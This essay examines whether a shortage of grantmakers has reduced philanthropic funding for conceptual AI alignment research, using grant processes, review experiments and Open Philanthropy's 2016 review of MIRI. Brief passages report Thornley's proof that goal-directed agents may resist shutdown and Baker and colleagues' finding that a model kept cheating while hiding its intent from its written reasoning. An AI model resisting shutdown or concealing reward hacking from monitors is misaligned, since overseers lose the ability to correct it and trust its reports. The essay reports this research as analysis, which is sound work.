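# Grantmaker staffing and the funding of conceptual AI alignment research

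## What grantmakers do and what conceptual alignment work is

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their aims line by line, and training can produce aims that only resemble the ones the developers had in mind.

Companies do much of this research themselves. Much of the rest depends on philanthropic money, and therefore on grantmakers (some funders call them program officers), who investigate funding opportunities and recommend grants. Funders have complained for years that they have too few grantmakers. This complaint often comes with the claim that the shortage has hurt conceptual research most, because only a handful of experts can judge it and they have little time.

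### Conceptual and empirical research

Conceptual alignment work advances mainly through argument, definition and proof. Its mathematical part is usually called theoretical work. Empirical alignment work has the same aim but advances through experiments on trained models.

Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown is a clear example of conceptual alignment work. He asks whether a capable agent with goals of its own would let people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his 2024 argument. Someone may press the agent's shutdown button, and the agent can make a press more likely, make it less likely, or leave the button alone. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and do not depend on which options are available. He also assumes that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the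 button, not about the tampering itself. Under these and similar conditions, he proves that an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers some prospect with the button unpressed to some prospect with the button pressed, and will reliably cause the press if it has the opposite preference. Many agents would expect to achieve more by staying on, so many would resist shutdown.

A competent logician can check that proof, but a funder has the harder task of judging whether its assumptions fit any system that someone will build, and whether theorems of this sort bring anyone closer to a safe one.

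The experiments on "subliminal learning" that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025 offer a comparison. They told one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it write unrelated text, such as continuations of number sequences. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, although the numbers never mentioned cats. Another group found the effect in a different model, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) later attributed it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The dispute may take a while to settle, but a grantmaker with modest knowledge of the subject can see a method, a result, and other people trying to repeat it.

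Some projects do both. At the Alignment Research Center, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of a simple neural network with random weights over random inputs. The usual method, sampling, runs many inputs through the network and takes the mean of the outputs. Their method runs no inputs and instead tracks an approximate statistical description of the numbers inside the network from layer to layer, then uses it to estimate the average output. For a network of width *n* and a mean squared error of order *ε*², sampling takes time of order *n*²/*ε*². They prove that their best method takes time of order only *n*/*ε*², given a fixed number of layers, a small enough error target and some conditions on the network. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, it beats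 sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

Those numbers are enough to judge whether the method is efficient. The reason to fund it, though, is that sampling seldom finds very rare behaviour, and an analytic estimate might let developers train against rare catastrophes. The main results concern random networks, so funders still have to rely on expert opinion about whether the method will ever work on trained language models.

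The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research by how people can evaluate it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he compares empirical alignment research to normal science, where one can ask whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research people have to rely on "just thinking about it", and he considers humanity's record there much weaker. He groups mathematics with normal science because mathematicians have strong methods for checking proofs. Those methods can establish correctness, but a grantmaker considering mathematical alignment work must also judge whether the definitions capture anything that matters about real AI systems, and proof checkers don't help with that. For funding purposes, most theory therefore counts as conceptual work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses the phrase "fuzzy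 tasks" for work that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and finds many of them in alignment research. The paper is about AI agents doing research, but a person evaluating a grant proposal faces the same lack of criteria.

### From proposal to grant

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder in the field. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, most grants begin when an investigator notices a promising person or organisation, though the funder also runs occasional open calls. After a first conversation, the investigator writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. This triage step keeps staff and applicants from spending weeks on a grant that senior staff would turn down. Proposals from open calls often skip it, as do renewals of about the same size.

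The investigation itself takes one to three months, or four to six for complex and multi-year grants. The investigator asks what the applicant would do, why it would matter, what might go wrong, and what the applicant could do with more or less money. Because applicants have an incentive to overstate their case, grantmakers also consult people who have worked with the applicant and neutral experts who can judge the output, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation whose main funder is Coefficient. Coefficient estimates that an investigation takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time; Open Philanthropy estimated 2 to 10 hours on an older page. Neither estimate includes the investigator's own hours, which would be the most useful figure to have.

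Next the investigator expands the note into a full case, and the manager and senior leadership decide on it, usually within a week or two. The remaining work is mostly legal and administrative. Coefficient recommends the grant to whichever body will pay it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, and that body does its own due diligence. More than 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage have been paid, so the decision is effectively made at the write-up. Afterwards the investigator checks in with the grantee, often every six months. Open Philanthropy has said that these conversations are central to renewal decisions.

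Only some grantmaking work needs technical expertise. A generalist can look into an organisation's budget, board or legal structure. Jake Mendel, a technical grantmaker at Coefficient, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that on large grants he often works with a generalist who handles the organisational questions while he thinks about which research agendas are promising. Technical expertise also matters for triaging applications, weighing referees' opinions, which sometimes conflict, and judging at renewal whether a year of theoretical work amounted to progress.

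Expertise also matters in the write-up. Coefficient Giving's *Projects, People and Processes* says that the decision-maker generally knows much less than the program officer, who knows much less than the applicant. Open Philanthropy initially dealt with this by delegating. Helen Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes a rule, in force by March 2017, that senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. Up to 10% could go ahead without meeting either test. Toner adds that a grant did not need a strong track record or demonstrable evidence behind it, because a highly informed person would exercise judgement instead. In principle, that leaves plenty of room for obscure theory, provided the funder employs somebody who understands it.

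At every stage, grantmakers are trying to judge whether the project would matter if it went well and whether these people can carry it out. A funder short of time can rely on the second judgment. Toner writes that when a person or organisation was strong enough, Open Philanthropy did not want to worry too much about whether the idea looked strong. In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Sophie Kim (2026) proposes separating the two questions completely, with specialists writing project plans in advance so that funders need only ask who can execute them. This seems unlikely to work for much of conceptual research, where the plan is often an idea that only its author knows how to pursue.

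In active grantmaking, the funder identifies a missing project and recruits people to start it, rather than waiting for a proposal. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes how his team at Coefficient finds a gap, headhunts a founder and helps set up the new organisation. He says this takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. Some grantmaking falls between these two approaches. Mendel spends most of his time soliciting better proposals. He writes requests for proposals (public calls for applications on stated subjects), pitches research agendas to people who might take them up, and persuades applicants to make bigger plans. Jason Gross, a researcher, asked him for $10,000 of computing time. Their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and a colleague, who later founded a company that works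 on proving software correct.

### Who supplies the money

Coefficient mostly advises other donors on their giving. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to give about $1 billion for AI in 2026, including policy work, and expected more from dozens of other funders Coefficient advises. 80,000 Hours estimates that all donors together gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, and says no other grantmaker in the field is close to Coefficient in size. Longview Philanthropy also advises wealthy donors. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund give smaller amounts, and the UK government's AI Security Institute runs its own programme. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that between 30 and 60 people in the world work as AI safety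 grantmakers. Because the field is so small, one specialist joining or leaving can change how much funding a whole line of research receives.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim about conceptual work rests on three premises:

1. The teams that judged technical proposals were small.
2. Theoretical proposals take more expert time per grant than empirical ones.
3. The shortage therefore reduced funding for conceptual work more than for empirical work.

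A shortage of grantmakers that slows every grant equally doesn't change the share of funding that goes to conceptual work. That share falls only if grantmakers under pressure delay or drop the proposals that take longest to judge. They might not, since a theorist with a great reputation can get money quickly on trust. A low total for conceptual work is therefore weak evidence that the shortage has put it at a disadvantage. The more relevant evidence is its share of funding and whether that share changes when staffing does.

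In a comment on Mendel's post, a fellow grantmaker wrote that without Mendel, Coefficient's grants in theory and interpretability would have been fewer and less impactful, because he judges such proposals faster and is more comfortable defending them. This is good evidence that what a funder supports depends on its staff's expertise. But interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, is largely experimental, so the comment does not show that a lack of expert staff hurts theory more than empirical work.

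There are two rival explanations. One is that funders had time to look at conceptual work and doubted its value. Some grantmakers do hold strong views of this kind, which a staffing shortage wouldn't explain. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* (2026), whose anonymous author distributes a private donor's money, favours ambitious theory, gives low priority to most interpretability work, and passes over machine learning theory that lacks a clear path to aligning superintelligence.

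The other possibility is that too few fundable proposals existed. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical funding. He added in the same comment that when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

The three explanations lead one to expect different things. (The funding bar is the minimum expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant.)

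| Explanation | A theory specialist joins the staff | An open call has plenty of expert reviewers | Reasons for turning work down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few evaluators | Conceptual grants rise faster than empirical ones | Many conceptual proposals clear the funding bar | Lack of time; no close reading |
| Doubt about the work's value | Little changes, unless the specialist disagrees with the funder | Reviewers read the proposals closely and score them low | Objections to the research itself |
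| Too few fundable proposals | The specialist searches and finds little | Few good conceptual proposals arrive | Little to turn down; money for theory sits unspent |

Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. A grantmaker who writes a good call for theory proposals gets more of them, so a shortage of proposals may itself result from a shortage of grantmakers. Staffing can also cause doubts about a proposal's merits. One critic who replied to Mendel thought Coefficient was able to fund work on the hard parts of alignment but mostly did not, because most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to see why the work might help. If that is right, a rejection on the merits may still be a staffing problem, and it matters a great deal who read the proposal and how closely.

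## Why theoretical proposals may take more expert time to judge

If a shortage of grantmakers affects conceptual work most, the most likely reason is that theoretical proposals take more expert hours to judge than empirical ones. Coefficient Giving has not published figures for its investigators' hours, so the case for this is indirect.

### What a grantmaker can check

A grantmaker considering an empirical project can usually check something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the idea. The applicants have published experiments, and other teams may have rerun them. They can promise a dataset by March and a trained model by June, and in June a generalist can see whether the model exists. A theorist can't reliably promise a theorem by June unless most of it is already proved.

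| What there is to check | Empirical project | Conceptual project |
|---|---|---|
| Past papers | Experimental results | Arguments, definitions and proofs |
| Code | Often public, and an engineer can run it | Usually none |
| References | Many machine learning researchers can judge the methods | A few people follow the agenda, and they often know the applicant |
| Milestones | Datasets, trained models, finished experiments | Questions to work on, with no reliable dates |
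| Results | Measurements, including negative ones | A paper, a partial proof, or a reason for giving up |
| Replication | Another team repeats the experiment | Another expert checks the reasoning |
| Use by others | Researchers and companies adopt the method or test | Other theorists build on it; experiments may follow years later |

After the grant, the difference between empirical and theoretical work is clearest when a project fails. In a 2025 experiment that Carlsmith lists as an example of empirical alignment research, Baker and colleagues trained a model not to show bad intentions in the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The model kept cheating at its tasks but stopped writing down that it meant to. The method didn't work as hoped, but the experiment still taught developers something they could use. A theorist who drops an approach after a year may have learned something just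 as valuable, or may have got nowhere, and a funder who doesn't know the subject will struggle to tell which.

### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith, a former senior advisor at Open Philanthropy, was writing about how people could judge the quality of alignment research done by AI systems. Much of his argument also applies to grants.

He distinguishes between output-focused and process-focused evaluation. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow the physics, which is output-focused, or consider the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the quality of the peer review, which is process-focused. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and people rely more on the process when they are less able to judge the output. For a grantmaker, the output is the research itself, and the process is the applicant's track record and referees' opinions of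 them.

Carlsmith argues that fields are harder to judge when they can rely less on experiments and proofs. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. He thinks empirical alignment research does unusually well by this standard, because researchers can look inside a model and rerun experiments at computer speed. His examples of conceptual alignment research include the 2018 proposal to make AI systems safer by having them debate each other in front of a human judge, and several attempts to define agency mathematically.

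Carlsmith does not count all abstract research as conceptual. He excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, although it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Research can also stop being conceptual when it becomes testable. As AI systems improved, researchers became able to test some ideas about debate and deception that had been purely theoretical, but funders who had to decide before then could not use those tests.

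A grantmaker has some advantages over people judging an AI's research, whom Carlsmith had in mind. He points out that there is often good evidence that a human researcher is honestly trying to do good work, and that such evidence is harder to get for an AI. A grantmaker also only has to judge whether a theory is promising enough to fund, not whether it is true. Carlsmith thinks analytic philosophers agree fairly well about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers.

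Disagreement among alignment researchers is probably the best reason to expect theory proposals to take longer to judge. Carlsmith notes that researchers dispute which existing alignment research is good. In his experience, some people think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it basically irrelevant. A grantmaker who consults several referees on a theory proposal may receive similarly divided opinions, and must then work out whom to believe.

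This isn't conclusive, though. If another 40 hours of thought would not improve the decision, a sensible grantmaker will stop early and rely on the referees or on instinct. Carlsmith gives good reasons to think that people judge conceptual research less well, but that doesn't show that funders spend more time on it, and they could easily spend less.

His essay also gives funders a reason to doubt the value of the work. He is cautiously optimistic that building AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. He still expects conceptual research to matter on the way to safe superintelligence, but thinks those AI systems could do much of it. A funder who agreed might give theory a small share of its money no matter how many staff it had.

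The contrast with empirical work is also easy to overstate, because the importance of an experimental result can be hard to judge even when the result is easy to measure. Suppose a new training method cuts the rate at which a model lies in some test from 20% to 5%. The improvement is clear, but an expert could spend a long time on the conceptual questions of whether it would survive in a much more capable model and whether the test resembles any situation that matters. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case (an argument that a particular system is safe enough) is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many experimental results into one estimate of risk. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that automated research could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. A reader who replied to Carlsmith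 went further, arguing that developers can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by something like revenue, but can evaluate alignment only by human judgement, which may be faulty.

A grantmaker in a hurry can skip the hard question about an empirical project, because the project will produce a result to report whatever the answer is. A theory proposal leaves little else to ask about. The difference in review hours between theory and experiment would shrink if grantmakers took the question as seriously as they should.

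### Hours, dollars and the funding bar

Suppose that theory does take longer. What a funder should do about it depends on whether it is short of money or short of hours. A funder short of money should make the grants that do the most good per dollar. A funder with money left over and no hours should care about the good it does per hour, and should make a grant when

*s* × *D* / *h* ≥ *λ*

Here *s* is how far the grant's expected value per dollar exceeds the funding bar. If *s* is 0.5, each dollar does as much good as $1.50 spent on a grant that only just clears the bar. *D* is the size of the grant, and *h* is the staff hours the funder spends per approved grant. The funder ranks its options by surplus value per staff hour and works down the list until the hours run out. The threshold, *λ*, is the surplus value per hour of the last grant it makes.

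In a hypothetical example, a $300,000 empirical grant takes 15 hours to evaluate, and a $100,000 conceptual grant takes 60. That is $20,000 granted per hour for the empirical grant and about $1,667 for the conceptual one. To produce as much surplus value per hour of evaluation, the conceptual grant needs 12 times as much surplus value per dollar. A factor of 4 comes from the extra hours and a factor of 3 from the smaller grant.

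| Price of a staff hour (*λ*) | Surplus per dollar the empirical grant needs | Surplus per dollar the conceptual grant needs |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| $2,000 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| $200 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| $0 | any surplus | any surplus |

The ratio stays at 12 as long as the price of an hour is above zero, but it matters less as the price falls. At $10,000 an hour, a conceptual grant has to be seven times as good per dollar as a grant at the bar, and hardly any will be. When hours are plentiful, the price is zero and both kinds of grant need only beat the bar.

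If the time needed to judge theoretical proposals is what holds them back, hiring more grantmakers should raise their share of the money. For example, if a funder has 30 of the empirical proposals, each with a surplus of 0.2 per dollar, and 10 of the conceptual ones, each with a surplus of 0.6, every grant produces a surplus of $60,000. But the empirical grants produce $4,000 of surplus per hour of expert time, and the conceptual ones $1,000. With 450 hours, the funder makes all 30 empirical grants and no conceptual ones, even though the conceptual ones have three times the surplus per dollar. With 750 hours it adds five conceptual grants, and with 1,050 it makes all ten. The conceptual share of its spending rises from nothing to about 5% and then 10%. Adding more staff after that makes no difference, because there are no more proposals worth funding.

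Much of the penalty in this example comes from the size of the grant rather than from its being theoretical. A $100,000 empirical grant that took 15 hours to review would move $6,667 per hour, a third of the rate for the $300,000 empirical grant. A theory institute that could use $1.2 million would match the larger grant's rate of $20,000 per hour even if its review took 60 hours. A funder short of staff should therefore prefer large grants to theory organisations over small grants to independent theorists. A long investigation, such as Open Philanthropy's 2016 expert review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a theory group, is easier to justify for an organisation than for one person asking for a year's salary.

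The figure for hours also needs careful interpretation, because it includes time spent on proposals the funder rejects. If a conceptual proposal takes 15 hours to read, the same as an empirical one, but the funder approves only one in four, each approved grant takes 60 hours. Conceptual proposals would then be no slower to judge, and the extra hours would come from rejections, whether because the proposals were weak or the funder was sceptical. Hiring would still help, but a shortage of staff would not be the underlying cause.

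A funder also cannot know a grant's surplus until it has spent the hours needed to evaluate it. In practice, it decides whether to look closely based on a first impression, and a reader who knows little theory forms an inaccurate and unfavorable first impression of theoretical work. An extra grantmaker who cannot judge theory may help such work only by freeing up time for a colleague who can.

### Experiments on grant review

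Researchers in other sciences have run experiments in which experts judge the same proposals. These experiments examine novelty and agreement among reviewers, not theoretical work specifically, and they measure scores rather than time spent reviewing. They are still relevant to whether more expert attention would lead to better decisions or more generous ones.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run during a real funding round at an American medical school. The school asked for ideas on endocrine disease and received 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished faculty members as reviewers. About a third had published on the disease, a third had written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to it. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly chosen proposals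 from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them. This gave 2,130 scores.

The reviewers who knew the most about a proposal's subject gave the lowest scores. Those who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher on average than those who had. Boudreau and colleagues also compared each proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers, and found that scores rose by about one point from the closest match to the most distant. The researchers think experts notice more flaws, because most readers can easily see a proposal's benefits but not its technical problems.

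Hiring a theory specialist might therefore not lead to more funding for theory, because the specialist might be the toughest critic of theoretical proposals on the staff. But the experiment also suggests that expertise is hard to replace. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores moved each one by an average of 32 places out of 150. The experts also seemed better at telling the strong proposals apart, and Boudreau and colleagues doubt that averaging the opinions of many less expert reviewers can make up for what they miss. The experiment had no independent measure of the proposals' quality, so this part of the evidence is only suggestive.

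The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored poorly. A linear fit predicted that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for factors including the author's publications and citations. Reviewers may have misunderstood unfamiliar ideas, but the researchers could not rule out that those ideas were worse on average.

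Some conceptual alignment proposals are highly novel in this sense, but many continue arguments that are years old. Where the penalty for novelty applies, extra staff may not remove it, because it seems to reflect doubt about the work more than a lack of time. Boudreau and colleagues found the penalty among reviewers both close to the subject and distant from it, and say that no amount of averaging will fix it.

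The other well-known experiment, reported in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), copied the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Forty-three reviewers assessed 25 real applications and showed no agreement about their quality in either scores or written critiques. They also did not agree on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the application.

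The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so this result doesn't show that expert hours are nearly worthless. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, explains that some had won money at the first attempt and the others after revision. Reviewers who can easily tell good applications from bad may still disagree about which good ones are slightly better. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee show this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 biomedical applications of all qualities, each reviewed by three experts. On a scale where 0 means that scores are unrelated to the differences between applications and 1 means that reviewers agree perfectly, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37 across all 72 applications. Among only the top few, it was low and sometimes zero.

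*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* similarly found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application in 81% to 82% of cases when the application was poor, but in only 33% to 35% when it was among the best. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often than pairs with less. Discussion doesn't obviously help either. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, put agreement between individual reviewers at 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed much more (0.67), but different panels agreed no better than chance. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among the experts who judge applications to a large European research programme.

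None of this shows that theory is harder to judge than experiment. The nearest evidence on that question compares academic fields. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. On a scale from 1 to 7, a reviewer's score typically differed from the average for the same application by 0.57 points. Disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, as one would expect from Carlsmith's argument, but the gap was only 0.07 points. An earlier Austrian study had found that reviews were *more* reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences. Hesselberg and colleagues also found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

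A single reviewer's reliability can be used to estimate roughly how many reviewers a proposal needs. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). At the Norwegian Cancer Society, where *r* was 0.29, it would take 8 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. At the Foundation Dam, another of the four funders, *r* was 0.18 and it would take 14. So a field whose reviewers are less reliable needs more hours of review for an equally sound decision. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites one study that put single-reviewer reliability at 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 in the sciences, which would mean 12 and 13 reviewers by the same formula.

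That difference is much smaller than the factor of 4 in the invented example, and it is in the opposite direction. Conceptual alignment research might be much harder to judge than history or literature, since the field is young and its experts disagree about the basics. But that difficulty would be specific to alignment. Academic experience doesn't suggest that argument-based work in general takes far more reviewing than experiments do.

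### Funding theory without a long review

Mathematics is also a problem for the argument. Pure mathematicians can't tell a funder in advance which theorems a grant will produce, and they often have no code to inspect and no useful milestones. Funders therefore rely heavily on track record, backing people who have already proved good theorems. If this works for number theory, it might also work for alignment theory.

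Conceptual alignment proposals may take more expert time to judge than mathematics proposals, partly because in mathematics other experts have already evaluated an applicant's past work. Referees have checked the proofs, and other mathematicians have used the results or ignored them. A program officer can learn this from a publication list and a few letters. Conceptual alignment research has fewer people to do this evaluation and less agreement among them, so a grantmaker has to do more of it alone. A mathematical track record shows that someone can prove hard theorems, which is most of what a funder of pure mathematics wants to know, but it wouldn't show whether a famous geometer who took up alignment would choose theorems that matter for AI safety.

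This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a funder only has to read a theorist's past work once. Say the first $100,000 grant takes 60 hours and three renewals of the same size take 10 hours each. The funder has then granted $400,000 in 90 hours, or about $4,444 an hour, more than twice the rate for the first grant alone. The extra reading time therefore mainly disadvantages newcomers. A funder short of staff might keep funding a respectable amount of theory but give nearly all the money to people it already knows. How much it loses depends on what a careful reading would have added. *Does peer review choose the best science?* points out that reviewers may learn something about an application that the applicant's past accomplishments don't reveal, but that they may add nothing, or make the choice worse, if they are biased or mistaken.

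A funder could also make small exploratory grants without a deep review. In the time it takes to investigate one $100,000 proposal, a grantmaker could spend two hours on each of 30 requests for $20,000 and give out $600,000. The exploratory grants would then need, on average, only a sixth as much surplus per dollar as the larger grant to justify the same time. This suits theory quite well, because a theorist often needs little more than a few months' salary. According to Hamilton, the Wisconsin researchers behind the NIH experiment proposed something similar for medicine, with a quick review to remove the weak applications and a lottery among the rest. This is a reasonable way to save effort, since reviewers agree much more about bad proposals than about good ones.

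However, small grants only put off some of the difficult judgement. After a few months, the funder has to read the drafts and decide which recipients deserve more funding. If six of the 30 recipients apply for a full grant, and having a draft to read cuts each review from 60 hours to 40, the funder needs 240 hours from somebody who understands the work.

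## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's theoretical work from 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, a theory group whose work very few people could judge. It consulted a dozen experts and published much of what they wrote, so outsiders can see roughly how much expert time the decision took and where the experts disagreed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, it spent several years mainly writing and speaking about the dangers of advanced AI, then changed its name in 2013 and turned to technical research. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, was highly mathematical. MIRI's researchers wanted a principled account of how a very capable system should reason and make decisions, because they doubted that anyone could make such a system safe without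 one. In May 2016 MIRI announced a second programme, closer to machine learning, which had produced too little for Open Philanthropy to review.

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

"Inductive Coherence", a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues at MIRI, is a good example of the work. One external reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), explains the problem using the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of pi. In standard probability theory, the probability that this digit is a 7 is either 0 or 1, because the definition of pi determines the digit even though nobody has computed it. A sensible person would say about 1 in 10. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a theory that gives answers like that and still passes basic checks, such as that the probabilities of the ten possible digits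 add up to 1.

No computer program can work out a fully consistent set of probabilities for every statement in a rich mathematical language, so the paper uses approximations. Its algorithm takes a statement *f* and a number *n*, which represents how long the algorithm has run, and returns a probability *M*(*n*, *f*). As *n* grows, the probability settles on a fixed value, which is 1 if *f* is provable and 0 if its negation is. The paper also requires the estimates to respect certain logical relations between statements, and proves that an algorithm can meet all these requirements.

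The algorithm is too slow to be practical, and MIRI never meant anyone to run it. A reviewer pointed out that its running time is doubly exponential in *n*. If it took exactly 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> steps, it would take about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and 18 billion billion for *n* = 6.

A companion paper dealt with learning patterns. For example, someone who has seen many digits of pi should be as confident that a much later digit is a 5 as that it is a 3, even without a proof that the digits are evenly distributed. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, did not think either paper was especially compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the two together because the simplest methods for respecting logic and for learning patterns turned out to be incompatible. Its attempts to combine them led to a result called logical induction, which later changed Open Philanthropy's mind about how much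 to give.

### Seventeen reviews and a hundred hours

Nick Beckstead, a program officer, led the investigation. MIRI sent him five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to lean towards work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and was now one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors. The other three advisors were Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt.

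| Work | Subject | Reviews by advisors or staff | External reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Software that reasons about proofs in its own logic | 2 | 1 |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | A probabilistic approach to approximation | 2 | 2 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that respect logical relations | 2 | 2 |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Predicting computations whose answers arrive late | 2 | 2 |
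| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Respecting logic and learning patterns together | 2 | 0 |

Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers, although the figures for the individual papers add up to only seven external reviews. The first paper had only one external reviewer because Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding anyone with the right background. Logical induction had none because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for risks from advanced AI, heard it in person and wrote the two reviews of it.

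Beckstead asked the two sets of reviewers different questions. He explained in an email to MIRI that the outsiders would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they advanced the reviewers' own field. The advisors would judge whether the results were progress on MIRI's agenda and whether more such results would reduce the risk from AI. The division was sensible, but it left the most important question to four advisors and a few staff. The eight outsiders could check the mathematics, but they could not judge whether a funder worried about AI should pay for the work.

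Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, much of it talking with MIRI's staff. He, Beckstead and the executive director, Holden Karnofsky, then met the advisors for a whole day. Open Philanthropy eventually granted MIRI $500,000, or about $5,000 for each hour of Dewey's time.

That figure leaves out everyone else's time. Suppose each of the 17 reviews took 10 hours and seven people spent eight hours each at the meeting. The total is then 326 hours, and the grant comes to about $1,530 per hour, close to the rate for the hypothetical conceptual grant that took 60 hours. The 10 hours is a guess and may be too low for some reviews. One advisor's notes on the "Asymptotic Convergence" paper show that they worked on the problem before reading the proof, gave up for the night, and started again the next day.

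MIRI's senior staff also put so much time into the review that Open Philanthropy counted compensation for that time among its reasons for the grant.

But the amount granted per hour of evaluation was low partly because of what Open Philanthropy concluded. It considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have come to $30,000 for each of Dewey's 100 hours. It made a small grant instead, mainly because it did not much like what it found.

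### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy published the reviews of the three finished papers without the reviewers' names. The reviewers do not appear to have dismissed MIRI out of hand.

The paper on proofs, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did best. It is about a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Each new version must be able to do the same for its successor. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out the obvious approach, in which a powerful logical system proves its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar instead used a series of increasingly strong assumptions about very large sets, each of which supports one more layer of checking. They also built a prototype that produces the proofs automatically.

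The external reviewer thought the paper presented the first system of its kind to support any number of layers, and called the paper exceptionally well written. They estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but that one of them could probably finish it in well under a year. They also noticed gaps that a non-expert might have missed. The paper had no worked example of a self-updating program, and apparently nobody had yet built the checker such a program would need.

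"Inductive Coherence" received less favorable reviews. One external reviewer found the theorems apparently correct and the paper clear, but not very interesting. The reviewer questioned why anyone should care about these particular logical relations, and what use a probability is if it becomes reliable only eventually, when a decision-maker has to act now and can't tell how far off the current estimate is. The reviewer had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The other reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and said the paper's importance was largely a subjective question.

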